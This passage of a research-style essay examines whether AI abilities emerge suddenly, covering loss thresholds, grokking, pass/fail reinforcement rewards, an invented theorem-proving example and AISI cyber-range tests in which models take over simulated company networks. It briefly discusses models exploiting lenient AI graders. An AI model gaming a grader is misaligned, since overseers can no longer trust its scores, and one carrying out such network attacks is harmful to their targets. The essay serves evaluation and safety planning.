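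| Model and further training | Perplexity on Basque | Accuracy on Basque tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy jumped by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000 when its training data included English. When it was trained on Basque alone, its accuracy never rose substantially, although its loss on Basque followed almost the same path. Of the two 13-billion-parameter models, the one with the slightly lower loss did clearly worse on the tests. Training on Basque alone had damaged the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which the tests depend on.

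This shows that low loss isn't enough to produce an ability, and that a forecaster can't apply a threshold to a different mix of training data. It doesn't refute the 2.2 threshold itself, which Du and colleagues claimed only for models that share the same training text, tokens and architecture. Elhady and colleagues also found that a suitable continuous metric would have given early warning, because the probabilities of the answer labels worsened within the first few steps, long before the accuracy gap became large.

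A different objection is that models may know the answers but fail at multiple-choice questions. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) examined a training run in which the model became competent at completing factual sentences by step 70,000 but at multiple-choice questions only by step 99,000. A similar delay could partly explain a flat stretch on MMLU. Du and colleagues' models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, which partly answers the objection. They attribute the difference between RACE and MMLU to the difficulty of the questions.

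A flat average may also hide changes that cancel out. Berti and colleagues discuss evidence that as models grow, performance on easy questions can rise and then dip, while performance on hard questions dips and then rises. The average score on a benchmark containing both could stay flat even though performance on each group changed. This can happen with continuous metrics just as easily as with accuracy, so researchers would have to track individual questions to rule it out.

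Extra training on a task can make some abilities appear earlier. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) trained models that still scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, two of Du's four threshold tasks, and used the resulting shift to forecast where the abilities would appear without the extra training. A model that lacks an ability when merely prompted may therefore gain it easily with training on the task.

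Patel and colleagues describe more evidence of predictability from DataDecide, a 2025 project that trained models on 25 different collections of text. Metrics based on the probability of the right answer made results on MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the final compute. But the predictions were about which collection would produce the better model, not where a threshold lies.

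### Luck in training

Most graphs of emergence show one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between.

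The split between the two groups of runs remained under a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer. A similar split appeared on MMLU when the researchers scrambled the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times. One group of runs rarely gave a valid answer, and the other scored at chance or better. A statistical test on the loss gave strong evidence against a single cluster (p < 0.001). When the researchers used a model three times larger, all 80 runs scored about chance or better.

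So the metric didn't create the difference between success and failure. But the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size. Suppose this share is 30%, 50% and 70% at three successive sizes. A company that trains one model of each size would see a single clean jump from failure to success about half the time, and the size at which it happened would depend on luck.

One change in the addition experiment was abrupt even across many runs. Models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, but highly successful runs appeared at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for learning the task. Most runs succeeded only in models well above that size, so a graph with one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

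Du and colleagues found that three separately trained models began to improve at the same loss. Luck therefore seems less likely to explain the result, though three models is still a small sample.

Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that pooled thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is good evidence against a universal model size at which abilities suddenly appear. It is weaker evidence against sharp transitions within a single family of models, because pooling many families that jump at different sizes would produce a gentle slope. GPT-3 and LaMDA, for example, made the same jump in arithmetic at very different sizes.

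### Almost none of this is about proofs

None of these experiments tests theorem proving. The closest tasks are the word problems in GSM8K, which require only a final number. Du and colleagues didn't rescore them with a continuous metric. The clearest thresholds and bends come from exam questions, transliteration, rewritten dates and invented biographies.

The loss-threshold study would also be hard to repeat for theorem proving. It relied on the probability of the right option, but proving a theorem involves no list of options, and a theorem can have more than one correct proof. The convexity test would be easier to apply because it uses only pass/fail results, which Lean can supply.

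A concave curve would be harder to interpret for a theorem, though. Larger models might switch to a line of argument whose probability grows faster, and that alone would bend the curve, by the earlier reasoning about the better of two methods. The test also needs small models to succeed sometimes. Some of Hu's smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts on tasks with answers only a few tokens long, and a Lean proof can run to thousands of tokens.

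## Sudden learning during training

A graph of emergence usually has one point per model, so a family of models may supply only four or five points. A single training run can supply hundreds, because researchers can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, as often as they like. They can then see whether an ability took ten training steps or ten thousand to appear, and examine the model's internals before, during and after the change.

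### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets them right. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported this in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks and gave the effect its name.

The best-understood case of sudden learning is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

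*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the jump in grokking may be abrupt only under a particular metric, such as accuracy. But here the loss on the test sums also fell suddenly, so pass/fail scoring can't explain the jump.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles using trigonometric identities, and scores each possible answer c by

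cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For any single k, some wrong answer scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves peak together only at the right answer. When the researchers kept only these five waves in the network's output, its loss fell by 70%. When they removed the internal activity that carries the waves, the network did worse than random guessing.

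Knowing the five waves allowed them to define two progress measures, quantities that track how far a mechanism has formed. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five waves remain. Excluded loss is its loss on the training sums without those waves, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. They divided training into three phases:

| Epochs | Loss on test sums | Inside the network |
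|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | It memorises the training sums without using the five waves |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | The mechanism for adding angles gradually forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

The last phase depends on weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Once the network can add, the weights that store memorised answers are no longer useful, so the penalty removes them. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never grokked. With enough training data, test loss no longer lagged behind training loss, but both still dropped sharply.

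So the behaviour changed suddenly, while the mechanism behind it took 8,000 epochs to form. Nobody could have used either measure to predict the jump, because both require the five frequencies, which came from studying the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) cites several early-warning signals that researchers have since proposed, some based on the geometry of the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers have looked back after training and matched changes in one widely studied geometric measure, the local learning coefficient, to known events, but haven't yet used it to predict an event. It also warns that nobody has shown that the numbers from grokking experiments apply to large language models, which train on far more data and repeat it far less.

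### Learning parities

In grokking, a memorised solution hides the new one. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports sudden learning even in networks that saw fresh examples at every step and so had nothing to memorise.

The task is to read a string of n bits and say whether the number of 1s among k particular bits is odd or even. Nobody tells the network which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. If bits 3, 17 and 40 matter, a rule based on bits 3, 17 and 41 would be right exactly half the time, so finding two of the three bits is no better than guessing.

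Networks of many designs stayed at chance for a long time and then quickly learned the task. The timing suggests that they were not searching at random for the right bits. Random search sometimes succeeds early, but in a million training runs, no network finished much sooner than was typical. Networks with the same starting weights also took about the same time, even when they saw different examples.

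The mathematical analysis by Barak and colleagues gives a better explanation. From the start, training changes the weights for the relevant bits slightly more than the other weights. It gradually amplifies this difference, but the change doesn't show up in loss or accuracy. For one idealised network, they prove that the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the time before the network learns the task.

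The plateau isn't a property of the task alone. In two of the fifteen main network designs, the error fell steadily from the beginning.

Anyone who knew the relevant bits could predict the jump by watching their weights grow, but would already have the solution. Barak raised this difficulty about forecasting success from a task's separate steps. Loss, the smooth measure behind the mirage argument, can be measured before the solution is known, but in both of these experiments it plateaued just as accuracy did.

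### Jumps inside a smooth loss

Language models also change suddenly during training when measured with continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues that measured how much a model benefits from a longer context, by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a text from its loss on the 500th. This difference changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the overall loss had only a small bump. In the same period, the models formed induction heads, components that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. For example, after "A B C A B", an induction head predicts C.

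Even when a model learns an ability suddenly, its parts may have changed gradually. The survey cites controlled experiments in which many attention heads each developed slowly and their combined effect produced the sharp change.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, share the view, mentioned earlier, that a smooth average loss hides many such jumps. To look for the skills involved, they trained a network with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on 5,000 output digits every 20 steps. They then divided each change in loss among the directions in which the weights had moved:

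share of direction b ≈ (slope of the loss along b) × (distance moved along b)

They added a correction for curvature, then grouped digits whose curves had similar shapes. In the purest group, 97.3% of the digits required carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped the digits by their ordinary loss curves instead, no group exceeded 51.4%. They also applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Many of the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

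The evidence that these skills appeared suddenly is weaker than the evidence that the method can find them. Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a point, however gentle. In 35.5% of the groups, this point came after the average loss had levelled off, which is evidence about timing more than sharpness. For each direction, the method also excludes nearly half of the digits because their loss along it rose. The ordinary loss on the grouped digits stayed fairly smooth. This is almost the reverse of grokking, because one component of learning changed quickly while performance changed slowly. The researchers have tried the method only on small models, partly because it needs many checkpoints.

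Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report that several continuous statistics changed at the same time during training. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time, five times with different random seeds. At each checkpoint they sampled 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Two measures of how evenly correct words were spread through the text also changed, while the loss remained smooth.

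These statistics are continuous, but they are all calculated from a pass/fail judgement on each word. "You" counts as correct only if all three letters are right, so compounding letter errors alone would make longer words appear later than shorter ones. The model also normally wrote the most probable character, which adds another cut-off because the correct letter has to become the most probable before it appears.

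One of the measures, dispersion, would change even if nothing special happened. It is the variance of the number of correct words in a stretch of 21 words, divided by the mean. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the mean is 21q and the variance is 21q(1 − q), so the dispersion is 1 − q. For incorrect words it is q. As the model improves, the dispersion of correct words falls from near 1, and that of incorrect words rises towards 1. Hong and Hong observed this pattern and took it as a sign of reorganisation. My calculation doesn't explain the brief reversal they saw around epochs 230 to 250, but it suggests that their statistics are less independent than they assume. They acknowledge that they tested only one design on one text.

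### When the reward is pass or fail

Most of these networks learned from text or from examples with known answers. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. For theorems, the obvious reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't.

In a simple version, the push towards or away from an attempt is proportional to its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If 1 of 16 attempts succeeds, the average is 1/16, so the successful attempt gets a push of +15/16 and each failure gets −1/16. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions by searching and rewarded only for correct answers. The model stopped improving after about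 2,000 steps, partly because there were so many groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.

Suppose that a training step uses 64 theorems with 16 attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts in total, and that the model has the same success probability on every theorem:

| Success probability | Steps with at least one success | Average successes in 1,000 steps | Chance of no success in 1,000 steps |
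|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1 | 36% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 102 | practically none |

All four models would almost certainly score zero on a benchmark with 100 attempts. But the first model will probably receive no signal during training, while the last will receive one about every ten steps.

Each success also makes the next more likely. In an idealised model, let p be the success probability and s the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)). Each training step raises s in proportion to the rate at which p changes with s, which is p(1 − p). If the constant of proportionality is 1, then while p is small, each step raises p by about p² and so lowers 1/p by about 1.

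Starting from a success rate of 0.1%, the model needs about 900 steps to reach 1%, another 100 to reach 10%, and fewer than 30 more to reach 90%. If it starts from 0.01%, the plateau lasts about 10,000 steps, but the final climb is just as fast. If both runs stopped after 2,000 steps, the first model would have mastered the task, while the second would still be failing at least 99.98% of the time. In this example, the learning rule stays the same throughout and no new mechanism appears. Real training also depends on luck, because at these success rates many steps contain no successes.

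Training with a pass/fail reward can turn a small difference between models at the start into a large one at the end. Changing the metric will not remove this difference, whereas pass/fail scoring of finished models only makes a small difference look larger.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for training on a mixture of short and long tasks, where each jump in difficulty can lead to a long plateau followed by a rapid rise to mastery. During the plateau, most of the reward on long tasks comes from lucky guesses, from which the model learns little. But practice on the shorter tasks still improves the skills needed for the long ones.

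### Problems the starting model never solves

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what happens when a model starts training with no successes. They gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a list of connections that formed a star with ten arms, each ten points long. The model had to write out the path from the centre to the end of a given arm. Its success rate stayed at zero under four training methods, including two that give credit for individual steps.

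The two methods that give credit for individual steps failed. VinePPO judges a step by having the model try to finish the task many times from just before the step and just after it, then comparing the success rates. If the model never succeeds, both rates are zero and the step gets no credit. The other method can use a stronger model to finish the task. This gave about half of the steps a non-zero score, but the model being trained still learned nothing and often ended up repeating characters. All four methods worked on a star with three arms of three points, where the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time.

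Adding easier problems to the training data enabled the model to solve the original task without any change to the training method, but only some kinds of easier problem worked. When half of the training problems had five arms of five points, the model also learned the larger stars in the original task. Stars with two arms of five points didn't help, because the model learned to check only two arms before answering. Stars with five arms of two points didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection. The experiments cover one small model and one puzzle, and the researchers had to write their own versions of several methods.

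*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had more success with partial credit. Its task comes from Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so that no model could have seen the solutions, and asked a model with 4 billion parameters to write programs that recognise a given sequence of colours. Before training, the model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each.

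Training with pass/fail reward alone made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the share of tests that each program passed. This reward improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They then switched back to pass/fail reward, and the share of programs passing every test stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before climbing suddenly to nearly 100%.

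The share of tests passed would have been a poor surrogate metric, since it had levelled off long before the jump. It was still very useful as a temporary reward, because it helped the model improve until its programs passed every test often enough for it to learn from those successes. The same approach failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose a little but no program ever passed them all.

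The model may have had some ability at the start, even though it failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems. Those 12,800 failures are compatible with an average success probability of up to about 0.02%. At that rate, Sun and colleagues' training, which used 768 attempts per step, would have produced a success about every six steps. Since pass/fail training stalled, the true rate was probably much lower, though not necessarily zero.

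### Graded marks as a reward

Proofs can be marked from 0 to 7, much as programs can be scored by the share of tests they pass. Suppose four attempts deserve 0, 0, 1 and 3. A pass/fail reward would count all four as failures. If training uses the marks instead, it pushes the model towards the last attempt, which scored above the average of 1, and away from the first two, which scored below it.

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used such marks to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs in ordinary prose. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, marked 16 attempts at each problem. The researchers first removed very easy problems and those on which the starting model never succeeded. Even so, all 16 attempts failed on 2% to 3% of the remaining problems.

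After the model had learned from a larger model's proofs, reinforcement learning raised its average mark from 33.3% to 44.9% of the maximum on ProofBench, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on IMO-ProofBench. A program that combined many attempts raised the averages to 62.6% and 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens on IMO-ProofBench. All these figures are average marks, so they don't show how many proofs were complete.

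A reward for partial progress can also discourage complete proofs. For example, a model might be able to choose between a safe partial solution that always earns 3 points out of 7 and a risky idea that yields a complete proof 30% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. The risky idea earns 2.1 points on average, so graded marks favour the partial solution, while a pass/fail reward favours the risky idea. The problem gets worse if the grader gives too many marks to arguments that merely look complete, as AI graders sometimes do.

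Qu and colleagues checked for this kind of exploitation by having an experienced team member read a sample of the proofs. The team member found no clear evidence of it, though the AI grader's marks were occasionally a little too high. The largest disagreement was over a solution to the second problem of the 2025 IMO, a long calculation that the team member judged incorrect because of an algebraic error and too many gaps. The AI grader in this comparison was Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the final tests, so the check doesn't directly show whether the model had learned to exploit GPT-OSS-20B, the grader that supplied its rewards.

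The starting model often wrote circular or unjustified arguments, which the same reader attributed to heavy training that rewarded only final answers. To encourage more rigorous proofs, Qu and colleagues suggest gradually making the marking stricter during training. This would resemble Sun's approach, which starts with partial credit and ends with pass/fail.

QED-Nano's average reward rose during training, but we can't tell from that curve whether the model went from failing on individual theorems to proving them within a few training steps. The researchers had removed the problems where such jumps were most likely, and the average would hide many jumps on the rest. Sun and colleagues recommend that evaluations separately track problems with no initial successes.

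## How to test a claim that an ability has emerged

Suppose a developer gives three models one attempt at each of 60 theorems and stops every attempt at 4,000 tokens. The second model took 4 times as much training compute as the first, and the third took 256 times as much. They prove 0, 0 and 36 theorems, and the developer announces that an ability has emerged. Six steps would test this claim:

1. Decide what counts as success, including the checker and the token limit, before collecting new data.
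2. Estimate each model's success probability from many attempts, with confidence intervals.
3. Add models or checkpoints in the gap where the jump happened.
4. Separate the theorems by difficulty.
5. Repeat the measurements with other prompts and training seeds.
6. Fit a forecast on the weaker models and see whether it predicts the stronger ones.

### Sixty theorems measured again

The first step is to write down the Lean statements, the axioms a proof may use, the program that runs the model, and how to count attempts that crash. The token limit needs particular care. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked up the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks. Tasks that take people longer generally needed more tokens, so a model can fail a long task that it could finish with a higher limit. In our invented example, the researchers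 find that the limit cut off many of the two smaller models' attempts mid-proof. They raise it to 32,000 tokens for every model and start again.

They then make 1,000 attempts at each theorem and train two more models to fill the gap, with 16 and 64 times the compute of the smallest. They sort the theorems into three groups of 20 by how long human experts take to prove them. (Sorting by the models' own results would be risky, because a theorem on which a model got lucky would land in an easier group.)

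The forecast comes from fitting the straight line of the task scaling law to only the three weakest models, with compute in place of model size. On the hard theorems, −log(success probability) for these models is 9.9, 7.6 and 5.8, so each fourfold increase in compute multiplies this value by about 0.77. The next two values should be about 4.5 and 3.4, or success probabilities of 1.2% and 3.3%.

| Relative training compute | Routine theorems | Medium theorems | Hard theorems |
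|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 37% | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| 16 | 51% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 64, forecast | 64% | 38% | 1.2% |
| 64, measured | 63% | 36% | 1.4% |
| 256, forecast | 74% | 62% | 3.3% |
| 256, measured | 75% | 60% | 45% |

On the routine theorems, the jump was a scoring artefact. Even the smallest model can prove them about a fifth of the time, but it scored zero because its proofs exceeded the old limit. The largest model does improve on it by writing shorter proofs, but that isn't the improvement the developer announced.

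Growth on the medium theorems was rapid but predictable. The success probability really did rise from 1.8% to 60% between the second and third of the original models, but results from the three weakest models were enough to forecast both of the stronger ones to within two percentage points. At 1.8%, a model that makes one attempt at each of 20 theorems will prove none of them about 70% of the time, so the original score of zero isn't surprising.

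On the hard theorems, however, the forecast worked for the fourth model but failed badly for the fifth. Random variation in the attempts can't explain the failure. Even if we move the 0.05% and 0.3% to whichever ends of their 95% confidence intervals give the steepest line, the forecast for the largest model is still below 9%.

Before calling this a change in the model, the researchers should check which theorems the weaker models proved. If all their successes came from two unusually easy theorems, the line reflects only those two and doesn't predict results on the other 18. The researchers should also try different prompts. If the fourth model reaches 40% with a different prompt, it already had most of the ability and the first prompt failed to bring it out.

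Repeating the largest training run with other seeds could also change the conclusion. Four runs that all score around 45% would suggest that the change comes reliably at this scale. Two at 45% and two at 3% would mean that when it appears depends partly on luck, as in the addition experiments. Few developers could afford to repeat their largest run, so they might have to repeat runs of smaller models or compare checkpoints from their one large run.

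A break that passes all these tests may still have an ordinary explanation, such as new training data that contained some of the proofs. To show that a new mechanism formed, researchers would need to examine the model's internals.

### Two errors in reading the curves

One error is to treat a jump in scores as a change in the model. Of the 36 theorems that the largest model proved in the original test, we would expect about 15 to be routine, 12 medium and 9 hard. Only the hard ones, about a quarter of the evidence cited in the developer's announcement, give any reason to think that a new ability emerged.

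The opposite error is to conclude that an ability has no threshold because a surrogate measure of it improves smoothly. Suppose the researchers also measured step coverage on the hard theorems and got 41%, 52%, 62%, 71% and 79% for the five models. Coverage rises steadily, but if they used the four weaker models to learn how success depends on coverage, they would forecast a success probability of about 4% for the largest model, roughly a tenth of the real figure.

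Checking a surrogate against stronger models, as recommended earlier for proofs, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The scaling-law forecast passed such a check on the fourth model. A surrogate that correctly predicts the results of one increase in scale may still fail on the next.

How serious each error is depends on the purpose of the test. Some dangerous abilities resemble theorem proving in that most of the harm comes from completing the whole task. If a developer mistakes an artefact for a new ability, it may delay a useful model needlessly. If it relies on a smooth surrogate, it may have no safeguards ready when models start to succeed. The second mistake seems worse to me in most such cases, although the first also matters if it happens often.

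The cause of the jump matters for forecasting the next model, but it makes little difference to the danger from a model that already succeeds 45% of the time.

For dangerous abilities, evaluators also need to decide what success rate is worth worrying about. An attacker who can try 100 times with a 1.4% chance each time has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts may trigger alarms that stop the attacker before the 100th try.

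### Milestones in the UK's cyber exercises

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that completed all 32. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reproduces a chart that groups the steps into nine milestones.

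Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack in ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10, the first model to do so. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. (An earlier report, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, gave GPT-5.5 only 2.)

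No sudden change is needed to explain the first completion, by Mythos Preview, even though the ability may seem to have emerged with that model if only completions are counted. Suppose every step is equally likely to stop a given model. A model that averages 16 of the 32 steps would then pass each step about 95.3% of the time and finish about 22% of its attempts. A model that averages 22 steps would pass each one about 97.6% of the time and finish about 46% of its attempts. The actual results, 0 and 3 completions out of 10, are both lower, but luck or a hard step late in the attack could explain the difference.

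Ten attempts are also too few to estimate completion rates precisely. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a success probability from 7% to 65%, and six out of ten with 26% to 88%, so the apparent doubling between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance.

The case for milestones is that they give earlier warning. An alarm set at half the steps would have gone off for Opus 4.6, before any model had finished the attack. An alarm set at completion gives no time to prepare, at least for that exercise.

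But an early alarm may be false, and if false alarms are common, people will probably learn to ignore them. A model that always completes the first 16 steps but stays stuck at the 17th for years could have the same average as a model that sometimes gets almost to the end. Reporting how far each attempt got, as well as the average, helps distinguish the two.

Testers who rely on milestones can also miss a danger, because the milestones follow the route the testers had in mind. AISI describes its ranges as sequential chains of hosts and weaknesses. A model that found a shortcut might complete the attack but reach few of the milestones, much as Goedel-Prover proved theorems though it could not prove many of the textbook's steps. Testers therefore need to count any completed attack, whatever route the model took.

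A chain of steps doesn't test the abilities needed after the point where a model gets stuck. The first version of Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI couldn't conclude that it was bad at the industrial part. The later version completed this range in 3 of 10 attempts. Testers could avoid this problem by starting some attempts from a later milestone, but they would then be measuring something closer to step coverage.

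### A range with no planned route

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, shows how abruptly completion results can change. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, and that the models that solved it found routes the testers hadn't placed there. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

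AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure ability and don't describe what the public versions will do.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, so its success probability on those terms is probably at least 76%. Success on a single task, such as Zero Energy, can rise steeply while ability in general grows more slowly. The increase from no successes to at least 76% between two models may therefore not show that a general ability has emerged, even though it looks like a clear case of emergence.

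Another test of the same two models supports this reading. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, also without planted weaknesses:

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These are large gains, but GPT-5.6 Sol already had some success at three of the four levels. It did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels don't seem to match what was difficult for that model. Separating tasks by difficulty would require a better scale.

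Some evidence points to a change in how the models work. Constantin reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. This evidence is still behavioural, and it would be more convincing if AISI could test intermediate checkpoints and find that success and the new behaviour appeared together.

Once a model always succeeds, its completion rate can't show further progress, but the time and cost of its solutions can. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

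### Safety margins and the spacing of tests

A developer that expects abrupt changes can set a safety margin, so that it acts before a model reaches the dangerous level. It can also test often enough that no model goes far past that level unnoticed.

Anthropic once set numbers for both the safety buffer and how often to test. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the company's first policy, from 2023, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level of capability and adequate protections weren't ready. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that this policy included a sixfold buffer. The company dropped that number in 2024 because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The 2024 policy required a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after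 six months of improvements made after the main training run. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more calculation, so three times the computing power used three times as efficiently is a ninefold increase. Anthropic had previously set the interval at three months, but found that this gave its teams too little time to test thoroughly.

The version in force since July 2026 has no numerical buffer and no compute interval. Anthropic promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. This is more flexible than a fixed interval, but it depends on the company noticing that a model is significantly more capable, which is what testing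 is supposed to find out.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The distance between the two levels in effect serves as a margin. OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it has built evaluations that it can run more frequently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, uses legal compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them.

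In cybersecurity, the margin was about one model. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced preliminary evidence that the next model, Astra, might be Critical, and described stronger monitoring and security. OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra was Critical, which is what a margin should allow.

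The invented data show why a number alone wouldn't be enough. On the hard theorems, one fourfold increase in compute raised the success probability from 1.4% to 45%. A developer that tested after every fourfold increase would have found nothing alarming at one test and a capable model at the next. A sixfold buffer would have helped only if the developer had recognised that the model at 64 units of compute was within a sixfold increase of being dangerous, but the developer had forecast a success probability of only 3.3% at 256 units.

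Real forecasts have failed in a similar way. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above the new trend. AISI isn't sure whether these results reflect a faster trend or a one-off jump. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests couldn't show how far above the trend it was.

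The two versions of Mythos Preview also make it harder to decide how often to test. AISI points out that a later version of the same model can noticeably change the estimates, so a developer that tests only new models may miss a change. Frequent short tests would catch more of these changes, while thorough tests are better at finding abilities that a simple prompt doesn't bring out. A sensible compromise might be to run a fixed set of short tests on every checkpoint and start a thorough assessment whenever success exceeds the forecast from earlier checkpoints.
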